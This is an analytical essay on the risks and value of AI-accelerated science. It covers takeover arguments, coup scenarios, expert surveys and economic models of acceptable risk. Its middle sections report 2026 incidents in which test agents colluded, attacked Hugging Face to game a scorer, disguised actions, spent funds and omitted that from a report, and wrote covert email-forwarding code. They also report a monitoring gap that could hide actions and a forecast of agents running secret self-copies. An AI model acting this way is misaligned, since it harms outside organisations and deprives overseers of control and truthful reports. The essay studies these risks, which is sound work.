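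Ord and his co-authors argue that nobody should believe a risk estimate of one in a trillion when it depends on a single argument, since scientists make mistakes much more often than that. Several independent arguments are much better, because if two each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and his co-authors do not conclude that the LHC is dangerous. Physicists had little reason to expect a disaster, and a mistake in a safety argument doesn't make one likely.

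Together, the evidence from cosmic rays, dense stars and the age of the Earth shows that existing colliders are extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But cosmic rays can only show that an experiment is safe if nature has already done something similar. An AI might propose experiments that create conditions found nowhere in nature, and physicists would need different arguments to show that those are safe.

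### Could new laws lead to new weapons?

New laws of physics could also be dangerous if they led to new weapons. Nielsen points out that the physics of 1901 to 1932 looked entirely beneficial, though it contained the ideas behind the atomic bomb. Even late in the Second World War, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the bomb would never go off.

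But the reasons to expect few practical uses for new physical laws also apply to weapons. Nielsen himself thinks a cheap way to make a large black hole is logically possible but implausible. On present evidence, knowing what dark matter is would probably not endanger anyone.

The danger comes from the AI that might discover new laws of physics, because a system intelligent enough to do that could presumably also do original biology, chemistry and weapons engineering. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up computational biology much more than high-energy physics. If they are right, people would face new biological dangers well before learning what dark matter is.

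### A century of discovery in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will more likely than not produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They estimate that this would require the world's research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or almost double every year. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, but they estimated in 2025 that the amount of research AI could do was growing about 25-fold a year. Once AI matched human researchers, the combined effort could therefore grow fast enough even if AI's growth then slowed a great deal.

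To show what this would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. Scientists discover fission in the middle of 1926 and test an atomic bomb around 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, he and his colleagues would probably have taken a much riskier course.

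If science became ten times faster, people would still need as much time as before to learn, argue and build trust, and parliaments and courts would keep their schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of ordinary progress in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If thinking, voting and negotiating also became ten times faster, only the dates of events would change.

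AI could also speed up defences by designing vaccines, detecting new diseases early and advising governments. Nielsen considers this the best answer to his own argument, since people have usually dealt with the dangers of new technology as they arose. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that richer societies tend to spend more on safety, and that some defences already exist, such as ultraviolet lights that kill germs in indoor air.

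But designing a defence is only part of the work. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorized the vaccine eleven months later, after Moderna had tested it on thousands of people. By then the virus had killed more than a million people. A much more intelligent designer could have finished at most two days sooner, though it might also have found ways to shorten the trials.

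A simple model shows when faster research helps. Suppose that a defence takes R years to invent and I years to test, build and install, and that people see the danger coming W years before it arrives. If AI makes research s times faster, both the invention and the danger come sooner, but installation takes as long as before. The time without protection is then

I + (R − W)/s,

or zero if this comes out negative.

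A defence might need five years to invent and five to install. If people have ten years' warning at today's speed, the defence is ready just in time. If research is ten times faster but installation is not, the warning shrinks to one year and the defence takes five and a half, leaving people unprotected for four and a half years. If nobody sees the danger coming, faster research cuts the unprotected time from ten years to five and a half.

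In this model, faster research makes foreseeable dangers worse and surprises less harmful. A slower world would handle mirror life better, because it comes with at least a decade of warning. Faster research would help more against a disease that appeared without warning. But the model treats one danger at a time. In the decade MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, ten times as many dangers would arrive each year, and the same governments would have to divide their attention among them.

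Some defences also create dangers. If one country could shoot down every incoming missile, it could attack a nuclear-armed rival without fear of retaliation. The rival might anticipate this and attack first.

Obedient AI could also weaken a long-standing check on dictators, who have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse their orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a ruler with a loyal army of robots would not need them, so one person or a small group could seize power and perhaps keep it permanently. Better AI later would not undo this, because the same people would control it.

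MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid progress to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years, but a faster world would also get through the same discoveries in fewer years. They do not claim that rapid progress would be worse overall than progress at the usual rate. They suggest several ways to make the fastest period less abrupt, including compulsory safety tests before companies release new models and starting the intelligence explosion earlier. If researchers improved AI software now, less room for improvement would remain when AI began to improve itself, so the later jump might be smaller and people would have longer to adapt. On that view, some acceleration today could slow progress during the most dangerous years, though it would also make those years come sooner.

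## What dangers come from the AI systems that would do the science?

Even if nobody misused its discoveries, an AI that can do original science might do things nobody asked for, and the people in charge might be unable to stop it.

An AI doing open-ended research is harder to keep safe than a pocket calculator, which does one short task, can't affect anything else, and gives answers anyone can check. The AI may work for days on a plan of its own, and it needs tools to run programs, search the internet and, in a few laboratories, operate equipment. Its results may also be too long or difficult for anyone to check fully.

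Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm, says that an agent is unlikely to commit a crime while someone is chatting with it. But the risk "goes up dramatically," he says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, when people give it a long task with difficult goals and walk away. Korman has a commercial interest in selling protection, but his description fits scientific research well. Some research problems also have no solution, and an AI trained to finish its tasks may look for another way to appear successful.

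Mathematicians can check an AI's proof with Lean, but physicists have nothing similar for an analysis of detector data or the design of an experiment. They often have to rely on the AI's own account of its work, which may leave things out. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a research agent that spent cryptocurrency without permission and left this out of its report.

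### The takeover argument

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that problems like these would be fatal with superintelligence. Their main premises are roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts a huge collection of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers.
2. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers want. Evolution, for example, favoured people who passed on their genes, but people invented contraception.
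3. An AI that can solve very hard problems will pursue its goals persistently and find ways around obstacles.
4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. The AI would not have to hate people to want them out of the way.
5. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
6. People would get only one try. A method of control that worked on weaker systems might fail on the first system able to take over, and nobody could then correct the mistake.

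Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a similar argument from the wider literature. The argument begins with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found he could not eat. His mistake was to state the wrong goal. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem goes deeper, because even if the goal were stated perfectly, training might produce a different one.

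The fourth premise is a version of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. An AI cannot finish its work if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist, whatever the work is. But this reason is much weaker for some goals. An AI that cared only about giving its best answer by Friday, on the computer it already had, would gain little from taking over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that nobody knows how to reliably give an AI such a modest goal.

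Small disagreements about the premises lead to very different conclusions. If each of the six premises has a 90 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. If each has a 60 percent chance, that chance falls to about 5 percent.

Joseph Carlsmith made an estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He assigned probabilities between 40 and 95 percent to his own six premises, which multiplied to about 5 percent by 2070, and later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Yudkowsky distrusts the method because, he argues, people who split an event into many steps tend to assign each step too low a probability and forget that the event could happen in other ways.

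### AI that obeys a few people

If researchers solved the problem of control, whoever controlled the best AI could become extremely powerful. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this could lead to a coup. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI, as MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn. Someone could secretly train widely used systems to be loyal to one person, and those systems might pass on that loyalty when they helped train their successors. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI abilities, such as weapons design and hacking, for themselves.

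The danger most closely connected with science is that a company could keep the strongest AI abilities private. If its AI researchers were far ahead of everyone else's, it could collect years' worth of inventions that no rival or government had seen. Better drones and cyberweapons could be enough to make this dangerous, even without any new laws of physics.

Some protections against people using AI to seize power make other dangers worse. An AI that refuses its own developer's orders might prevent a coup, but it would also be harder to correct if its goals were wrong. Giving many people access to the best systems would make it harder for one group to dominate, but it would also help more people build weapons. Nobody has yet used AI to seize a country, so the case for the danger of such a takeover is based on reasoning and the history of ordinary coups.

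### The attack on Hugging Face

Before 2026, most evidence that AI agents would do harmful things on their own came from artificial tests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

OpenAI let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate how its agents behaved during a test of their ability to hack into software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that mistakes in the test made some of the problems impossible to solve. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack.

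The agents had already found a way to produce the answers. According to their written reasoning, they expected an automated scorer to reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

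Some agents risked failing their own tests to get information for the others. In about 7 percent of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. But the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out of it.

OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. More incidents came to light over the next four months:

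- On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests that were set up wrongly. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) says that Meta has found intrusions by its AI too.
- In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents in tests. These included an attempt to trick a person into running harmful code, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reports.
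- On 25 September OpenAI said its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, for the second time in three months, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.
- On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests.
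- On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorized person. It never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI told NPR that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem.

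### How close this comes to a takeover

These incidents support two premises of the takeover argument. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, so training had not given them the goals the company intended. The agents also kept looking for ways around obstacles. The test asked them to hack into software, which made hacking a more natural next step than it would be in most research. But ITPro reports that another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian national healthcare database while doing research.

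The incidents provide much less support for the rest of the argument. The agents were trying to get a passing score, mostly by fooling a scoring program rather than people. Wijk and colleagues found no plan to take over the world. OpenAI was later able to switch off the model mainly responsible. A United Nations panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI. An existential catastrophe would require people to lose control permanently.

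Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is more worried. She writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that by about the end of February 2027, the best agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. They might then influence the training of later models and slowly gain control of the company, and eventually of governments that depend on its AI.

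Nobody can measure how far the world is from a takeover, so the 50 percent is a judgement rather than a finding. Her prediction about secret copies is more useful because it could be proved wrong within months, but it covers only what agents will be able to do, and they might never do it.

California blames OpenAI more than the technology, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested dangerous models in a badly protected environment. If so, better security would probably have prevented this attack. But that is only partly reassuring, because a superintelligence would be much better at finding weaknesses, and according to the takeover argument, one careless company is enough.

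The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July and also left out what may have been the worst part, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, in which California alleges they gained administrator-level access. Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

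Public alarm about AI is not evidence that it is dangerous. IBTimes UK reports that investigators traced computer failures at American banks, airlines and other organizations in November to ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug. After the failures, the US homeland security secretary had repeated a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible.

### Why speed adds to the danger

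Going faster gives researchers less time to learn from each generation of AI before the next one arrives. They can use AI to work faster, but then they depend on the systems they are trying to check. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

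Competition discourages a company from stopping to fix a problem, since its rivals may keep going. OpenAI's September pause in training lasted less than a week. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not confirmed this.

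AI could also shorten the time available by helping to build better AI. Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. Anthropic also says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May.

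Outside evidence is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to be conclusive, but they fit physicists' reports that AI is better at carrying out research than at judging it.

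AI's growing share of the work has not yet doubled the pace of progress. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index, and the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. Doubling the pace would have meant about 30 points a year. But research done in August will mostly affect later models, so the index may not show an acceleration until some time after it begins.

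### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) accepts for the sake of argument that AI might reach human-level intelligence, but doubts that it would then improve itself fast enough to leave people far behind.

The disagreement comes down to how long each improvement takes. Suppose that AI's ability first doubles in d months, and that each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before. Unless k is exactly 1, the time for n doublings is

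d(1 − kⁿ)/(1 − k).

Ten doublings make an AI about a thousand times more capable. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all ten take about two years. If every doubling takes a year, they take ten years. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 25 percent longer than the one before, they take about 33 years. Better AI researchers lower the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one, and harder problems raise it.

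Thorstad expects research problems to get harder, comparing research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. AI may escape the burden of knowledge, but it would still face the harder problems that remain.

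He also warns against assuming that rapid growth will continue. A well-known 1960 model, based on the accelerating growth of the world's population, implied that the population would become infinite in 2026. It is actually a little over eight billion.

This is a strong argument against an explosion that takes days or weeks. But a takeover might not require an AI a thousand times more capable than people. A very large number of systems only slightly better than the best experts might be enough, especially if they worked together as the agents did in July. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also requires AI to become superintelligent, but not suddenly.

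### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will become uncontrollable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organizations adopted them slowly. They distinguish between an AI's abilities and its power to affect the world. People decide how much power to give it, and they would normally want to see it work reliably in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones.

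American banks are behaving much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several banks now limit how long their agents can work and keep them away from passwords and critical systems. No bank has yet had an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with this view, because nobody gave the agents power over that company. They took it during a test, before OpenAI had released the main model to anyone. Cautious customers cannot prevent that kind of accident. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that companies and governments are now adding the missing safeguards, as they have after accidents with other technologies, but this approach works only if the first serious accidents are small enough to recover from.

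Swoboda and colleagues examine three arguments that critics often make in the media. One is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as false information and biased software. They find little evidence for this. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion at about the time fears of extinction spread, but the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. People can also worry about both kinds of harm. Even if the distraction were real, it would show only that people talk about extinction too much, not that AI is safe.

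Another of their arguments, which they call "checkpoints for intervention", is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI before it could destroy humanity. Events in 2026 give this some support, since OpenAI paused its training twice and withheld a model. But OpenAI also missed the July attack for days, so some of those chances could pass before anyone noticed.

### What experts estimate

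The largest survey of experts is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals, about 15 percent of those they contacted. Different groups answered different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

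| What the researchers estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause this | 5% |
| The chance that they cause it within 100 years | 5% |
| The chance that it happens because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% |

The median answer for an outcome caused by losing control of AI was twice as high as for the same outcome caused by AI in any way, though the first cannot be more likely because the second includes it. The researchers were probably giving rough impressions rather than careful estimates, and those who replied may have been more worried than those who did not.

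In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, spent months discussing the risks. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, so their accuracy may not carry over to a question like this one.

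Some experts have not encountered the main arguments. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field published in 2025, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence.

All three surveys took place before the attack on Hugging Face, and respondents might answer differently now. The survey questions also covered the whole risk from AI. None measured how much of that risk comes from speed, which people need to know to decide whether to go faster.

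## How much risk would faster science be worth?

Better estimates of the danger from AI would not settle whether to develop it faster, because people also disagree about how much danger is acceptable. Scott Aaronson has given a figure for the risk he would accept in exchange for the kind of knowledge physicists want.

### The Faust parameter

Aaronson's February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?* defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of an existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn "the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions", as far as they have answers. The name comes from the scholar in German legend who trades his soul to the devil for knowledge. Aaronson confessed that his own Faust parameter "might be as high as 0.02".

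His questions include what the true quantum theory of gravity is, what came before the Big Bang, and why anything exists at all. He added that he would not want the answers if everyone were going to die immediately afterwards.

One way to judge the figure is to put a price on it. Economists infer the value of a life from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Charles Jones, 2023) uses about $10 million for a 40-year-old American. At that value, a 2 percent risk of death costs each person $200,000, or about five years of average American consumption. Most people would probably not pay that much to learn what came before the Big Bang, and the sum doesn't include the loss of all future generations.

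The 2 percent was the highest risk Aaronson would accept, though some readers took it as his estimate of the danger. He clarified this the following month in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but there he also put the chance that the race to build AI plays a central part in human extinction at about 2 percent. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". One commenter on the first post had argued that nobody could reasonably put the danger below 30 percent. Someone who believes that should oppose the gamble even if they share Aaronson's Faust parameter.

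Some of the answers may also come before AI is able to destroy anyone. Aaronson argued that an AI powerful enough to end the world would first be extremely impressive. Whatever answers remained at that point would justify less risk than all of them together.

### Who may accept the risk for everyone?

A climber who accepts a 2 percent chance of death to reach a summit risks mainly their own life, while someone who builds a dangerous AI to learn about quantum gravity also risks the lives of people who have never heard of the subject. Aaronson named his figure during a year at OpenAI working on AI safety. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten said some people might find this worrying.

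Aaronson's post considers who gave AI companies the right to release language models. He asks in return who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electricity or the internet, and what right anyone has to take AI away now. This is a fair defence of the chatbots of 2023, but a much weaker one of a technology with a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, because people had time to adapt to the printing press and could correct their mistakes.

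People would also vote differently on the matter. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from economic growth, so they may accept more risk than rich people. Old and sick people have more to gain from better medicine. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be best for humanity. It also warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, since selfish developers might use the extra safety as a reason to go ahead.

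### The threshold formula

Suppose V(slow) is the value of the future if people do without faster AI, V(fast) is its value if they use faster AI and survive, and d is the chance that faster AI causes an existential catastrophe. If the future is worth nothing after a catastrophe, going faster is worthwhile when

(1 − d) × V(fast) > V(slow).

The highest acceptable risk is therefore

d* = 1 − V(slow)/V(fast).

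A Faust parameter of 0.02 means that V(slow) is 98 percent of V(fast). Aaronson in effect values a future with all the answers about 2 percent more than one without them.

His definition compares having the answers with never having them, but acceleration would only bring them sooner. Suppose that humanity will last another thousand years, that the answers make every year about 2 percent better, and that people would find them in twenty years anyway. Going faster then improves only twenty years out of a thousand, and the acceptable risk falls from one in 50 to one in 2,500. If humanity will last a million years, the acceptable risk is one in 2.5 million.

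The formula leaves out any risk from AI in the slow future. If there is some, V(slow) has to be multiplied by the chance of surviving it, which raises the threshold.

### Why wealth justifies so little risk

Jones applies this reasoning to economic growth, and his results depend mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves a person's life by the same amount, however rich they are. If γ is 2 or more, each doubling is worth less than the one before, and the total benefit has an upper limit.

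Jones starts with an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity in each year of use. He calls these risk figures "completely made up", so only the pattern matters. A year of life for an American is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption. People should keep using the AI until they are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. At that point, the harm from a 1 percent chance of death equals the benefit of 10 percent growth.

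If γ is 1, they should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but expose them to a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have faced a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the AI is twice as dangerous, they should never switch it on, for either value of γ.

In Jones's second model, people run the whole risk at once, when they adopt the AI. The case where γ is 2 is simple enough to work out by hand. The value of a year of life is

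u = 7 − 1/c,

where c is consumption compared with today's average. A year is worth 6 now, 6.5 if people become twice as rich and 6.9 if they become ten times as rich. Even infinite wealth could not raise it above 7, so an average American already has six-sevenths of everything that wealth can provide.

Jones makes each future year count about 2 percent less than the one before, half because people care less about later years and half because about 1 percent of them die every year. If consumption grows at a yearly rate g, the value of the whole future is

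V = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g).

AI raises growth from 2 percent to 10 percent and V from 325 to about 342. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/342, or about 4.9 percent. If AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, V would be 350 and the highest acceptable risk would be only about 7 percent, because people would grow rich without AI anyway and wealth beyond a certain point does little for them.

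### Why longer lives justify more

Jones's thresholds rise sharply if AI also halves the death rate, which in his model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

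In Jones's model, a second century of life does not lose value relative to the first the way a second car does. He says lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk, because both change a person's chance of being alive.

In Jones's model, people who care more about the distant future accept less risk if AI brings only wealth. If AI also lengthens lives, giving the future nearly as much weight as the present raises the threshold for acceptable risk above 90 percent, because longer lives make the population permanently larger and the model counts the extra people as a benefit. In a simpler example from Jones, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, so someone who wants as much total happiness as possible would accept a 50 percent risk of extinction. Many people would see this as a reason to doubt that way of adding up happiness.

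Jones also assumes that people either use the AI or do without it forever. Suppose they could instead wait twenty years and then have the same growth and medicine at no risk. With γ at 2, his equations then put the highest risk worth taking to avoid the delay at about 10 percent, instead of 29. If AI brings growth but doesn't lengthen lives, the figure is 2.7 percent instead of 4.9. These results are for the extreme case in which twenty years of work removes the danger completely. If the work removes only part of it, going faster looks better.

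Jones accepts that it may be best to delay while researchers make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds this option to his model. After its author corrected a coding mistake in 2025, pausing was the best decision in some cases.

Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people disagree. If 10 percent of the population died, the survivors could rebuild, and a model that included this difference would have lower thresholds.

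### Getting through dangerous stages faster

In Jones's model, people face no risk of extinction without AI. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that this leaves out an important reason for speed. People already have nuclear weapons and can engineer viruses, so they face some state risk every year they stay at the present level of technology.

They begin with a world in which the yearly risk depends only on the technology people have. Better technology may at first make the world more dangerous and later make it safer. Growing twice as fast then halves the time spent at each level:

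- A dangerous stage with a 1 percent risk each year has a total risk of 26 percent if it lasts 30 years.
- If people get through it in 15 years, the total risk is 14 percent.

Going faster may raise next year's risk, because a more dangerous technology arrives sooner. But it cannot raise the total risk in this model, because people reach safety sooner if the world eventually becomes safe, and a catastrophe is certain at any speed if it never does. Permanent stagnation is the worst choice for survival, because the yearly risk then never ends.

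This reasoning would give little comfort if we had no grounds to expect a safer future. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that people will make the future safer as they become richer. A rich society gives up less happiness when it spends on safety, and it has a more valuable future to protect. If governments respond sensibly, the danger first rises and then falls. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists have found in pollution.

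Their result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, the same property that made Jones cautious. If γ is above 1, extra consumption eventually matters so little that people spend enough on safety to have a chance of surviving forever. If γ is 1 or less, they keep choosing consumption over safety, and a catastrophe is eventually certain. So when extra consumption loses value quickly, people should take few risks to become rich, but becoming rich also leads them to spend more on safety.

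In one worked example, the yearly risk today is about 0.1 percent and γ is 1.5. Humanity then has about a 65 percent chance of surviving in the long run. If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. This small gain would be very valuable if humanity's future is long.

### When speed itself is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more cautious about transition risk, which comes from developing a technology rather than from living with it. A slower world would then not spend longer in danger. Whether speed matters depends on whether haste makes each new step riskier:

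- Ten risky inventions, each with a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, have a total risk of 18 percent at any speed.
- If haste raises the risk of each invention to 3 percent, the total is 26 percent.

They use an exponent ζ (zeta) to describe the effect of haste. If people go s times faster, and take no extra precautions, the risk of each step changes by a factor of

s^(ζ − 1).

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the risk of each step, and if ζ is 2, going twice as fast doubles it. Nobody has measured ζ for AI. OpenAI's incidents in 2026 suggest it could be above 1, since the company repeatedly found weaknesses in its safeguards only after its agents had got past them.

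A simplified version with both kinds of risk gives a best speed. Suppose that ζ is 2 and that the risks are small enough to add together. The total is then roughly

state risk / s + transition risk × s,

where s = 1 is today's speed. If the state risk is 4 percent and the transition risk is 1 percent, the total is 5 percent now, and people could lower it to 4 percent by going twice as fast. If the two figures are the other way round, they could lower it to 4 percent by going half as fast. Stopping is never best if stopping leaves some yearly risk in place, a point that also appears in a passage on the subject in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

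In the abstract of a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". That rate could be above or below the present one, and even if fast growth is safest for the economy as a whole, the same speed could be too fast for AI.

The writer James Pethokoukis draws a much stronger conclusion from their work. In *AI acceleration*, published in Faster, Please!, he argues that if making AI safe takes ten steps, people will face less danger by taking them in five years than in twenty. He concludes that slowing AI may be "the biggest risk of all". His example treats AI as a state risk. But in slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give building an AI "with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of a transition risk, and they say speed has an ambiguous effect on such risks. Their strongest argument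 for speed applies much more clearly to nuclear weapons and other dangers that people already live with than to the creation of superintelligence.

The argument for speed also assumes that protective technologies and dangerous ones speed up together. If new technology doubles the yearly danger every 15 years while better laws and institutions halve it every 10, the danger halves every 30 years overall, and humanity has a chance of surviving. If technology moves twice as fast but laws and institutions do not speed up, the danger doubles every 30 years instead, and a catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a similar example in which faster technology removes any chance of survival.

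They avoid this outcome by assuming that governments always choose the best policy, even if those governments care little about the distant future. They accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result. They also say their work is not an argument against regulating risky technology, since growth makes people safer largely by bringing forward the day when "regulation is severe". Their model therefore does not support combining rapid growth with weak rules for AI.

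### How quickly would waiting make AI safer?

The value of delaying AI depends on what people do with the extra time. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) compares how quickly research would make superintelligence safer with how quickly other dangers would build up in the meantime.

He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that risk by about one percentage point, so making it safe would take about 50 years. On these guesses, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it adds less than one percentage point to all other existential risks combined, some of which a safe superintelligence could have prevented.

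Natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are too rare to matter here. McAleese uses Toby Ord's estimate that their total risk is about one in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percentage points a year. Engineered diseases are a bigger concern. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance that they cause an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in 30, or roughly 0.03 percentage points a year. Even so, delay would lower the total risk by about thirty times as much as engineered diseases would raise it.

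That result depends heavily on the one percentage point, which McAleese calls very uncertain. If safety research lowered the danger by only a hundredth of a point each year, waiting would make things worse. A delay could also raise the risk from AI itself. Computer chips would keep improving during a pause, for example, so AI ability might jump suddenly when the pause ended. A war could have a similar effect by starting a race.

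McAleese also expects safety research to become more useful as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers will know what kind of system they have to make safe. A year of delay just before the first superintelligence is used might therefore be worth several years of delay now. This fits Bostrom's advice to move quickly and pause at the end. But companies would have to stop when they are closest to their goal, and someone would have to make sure that none of them continued in secret.

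### The interests of people alive today

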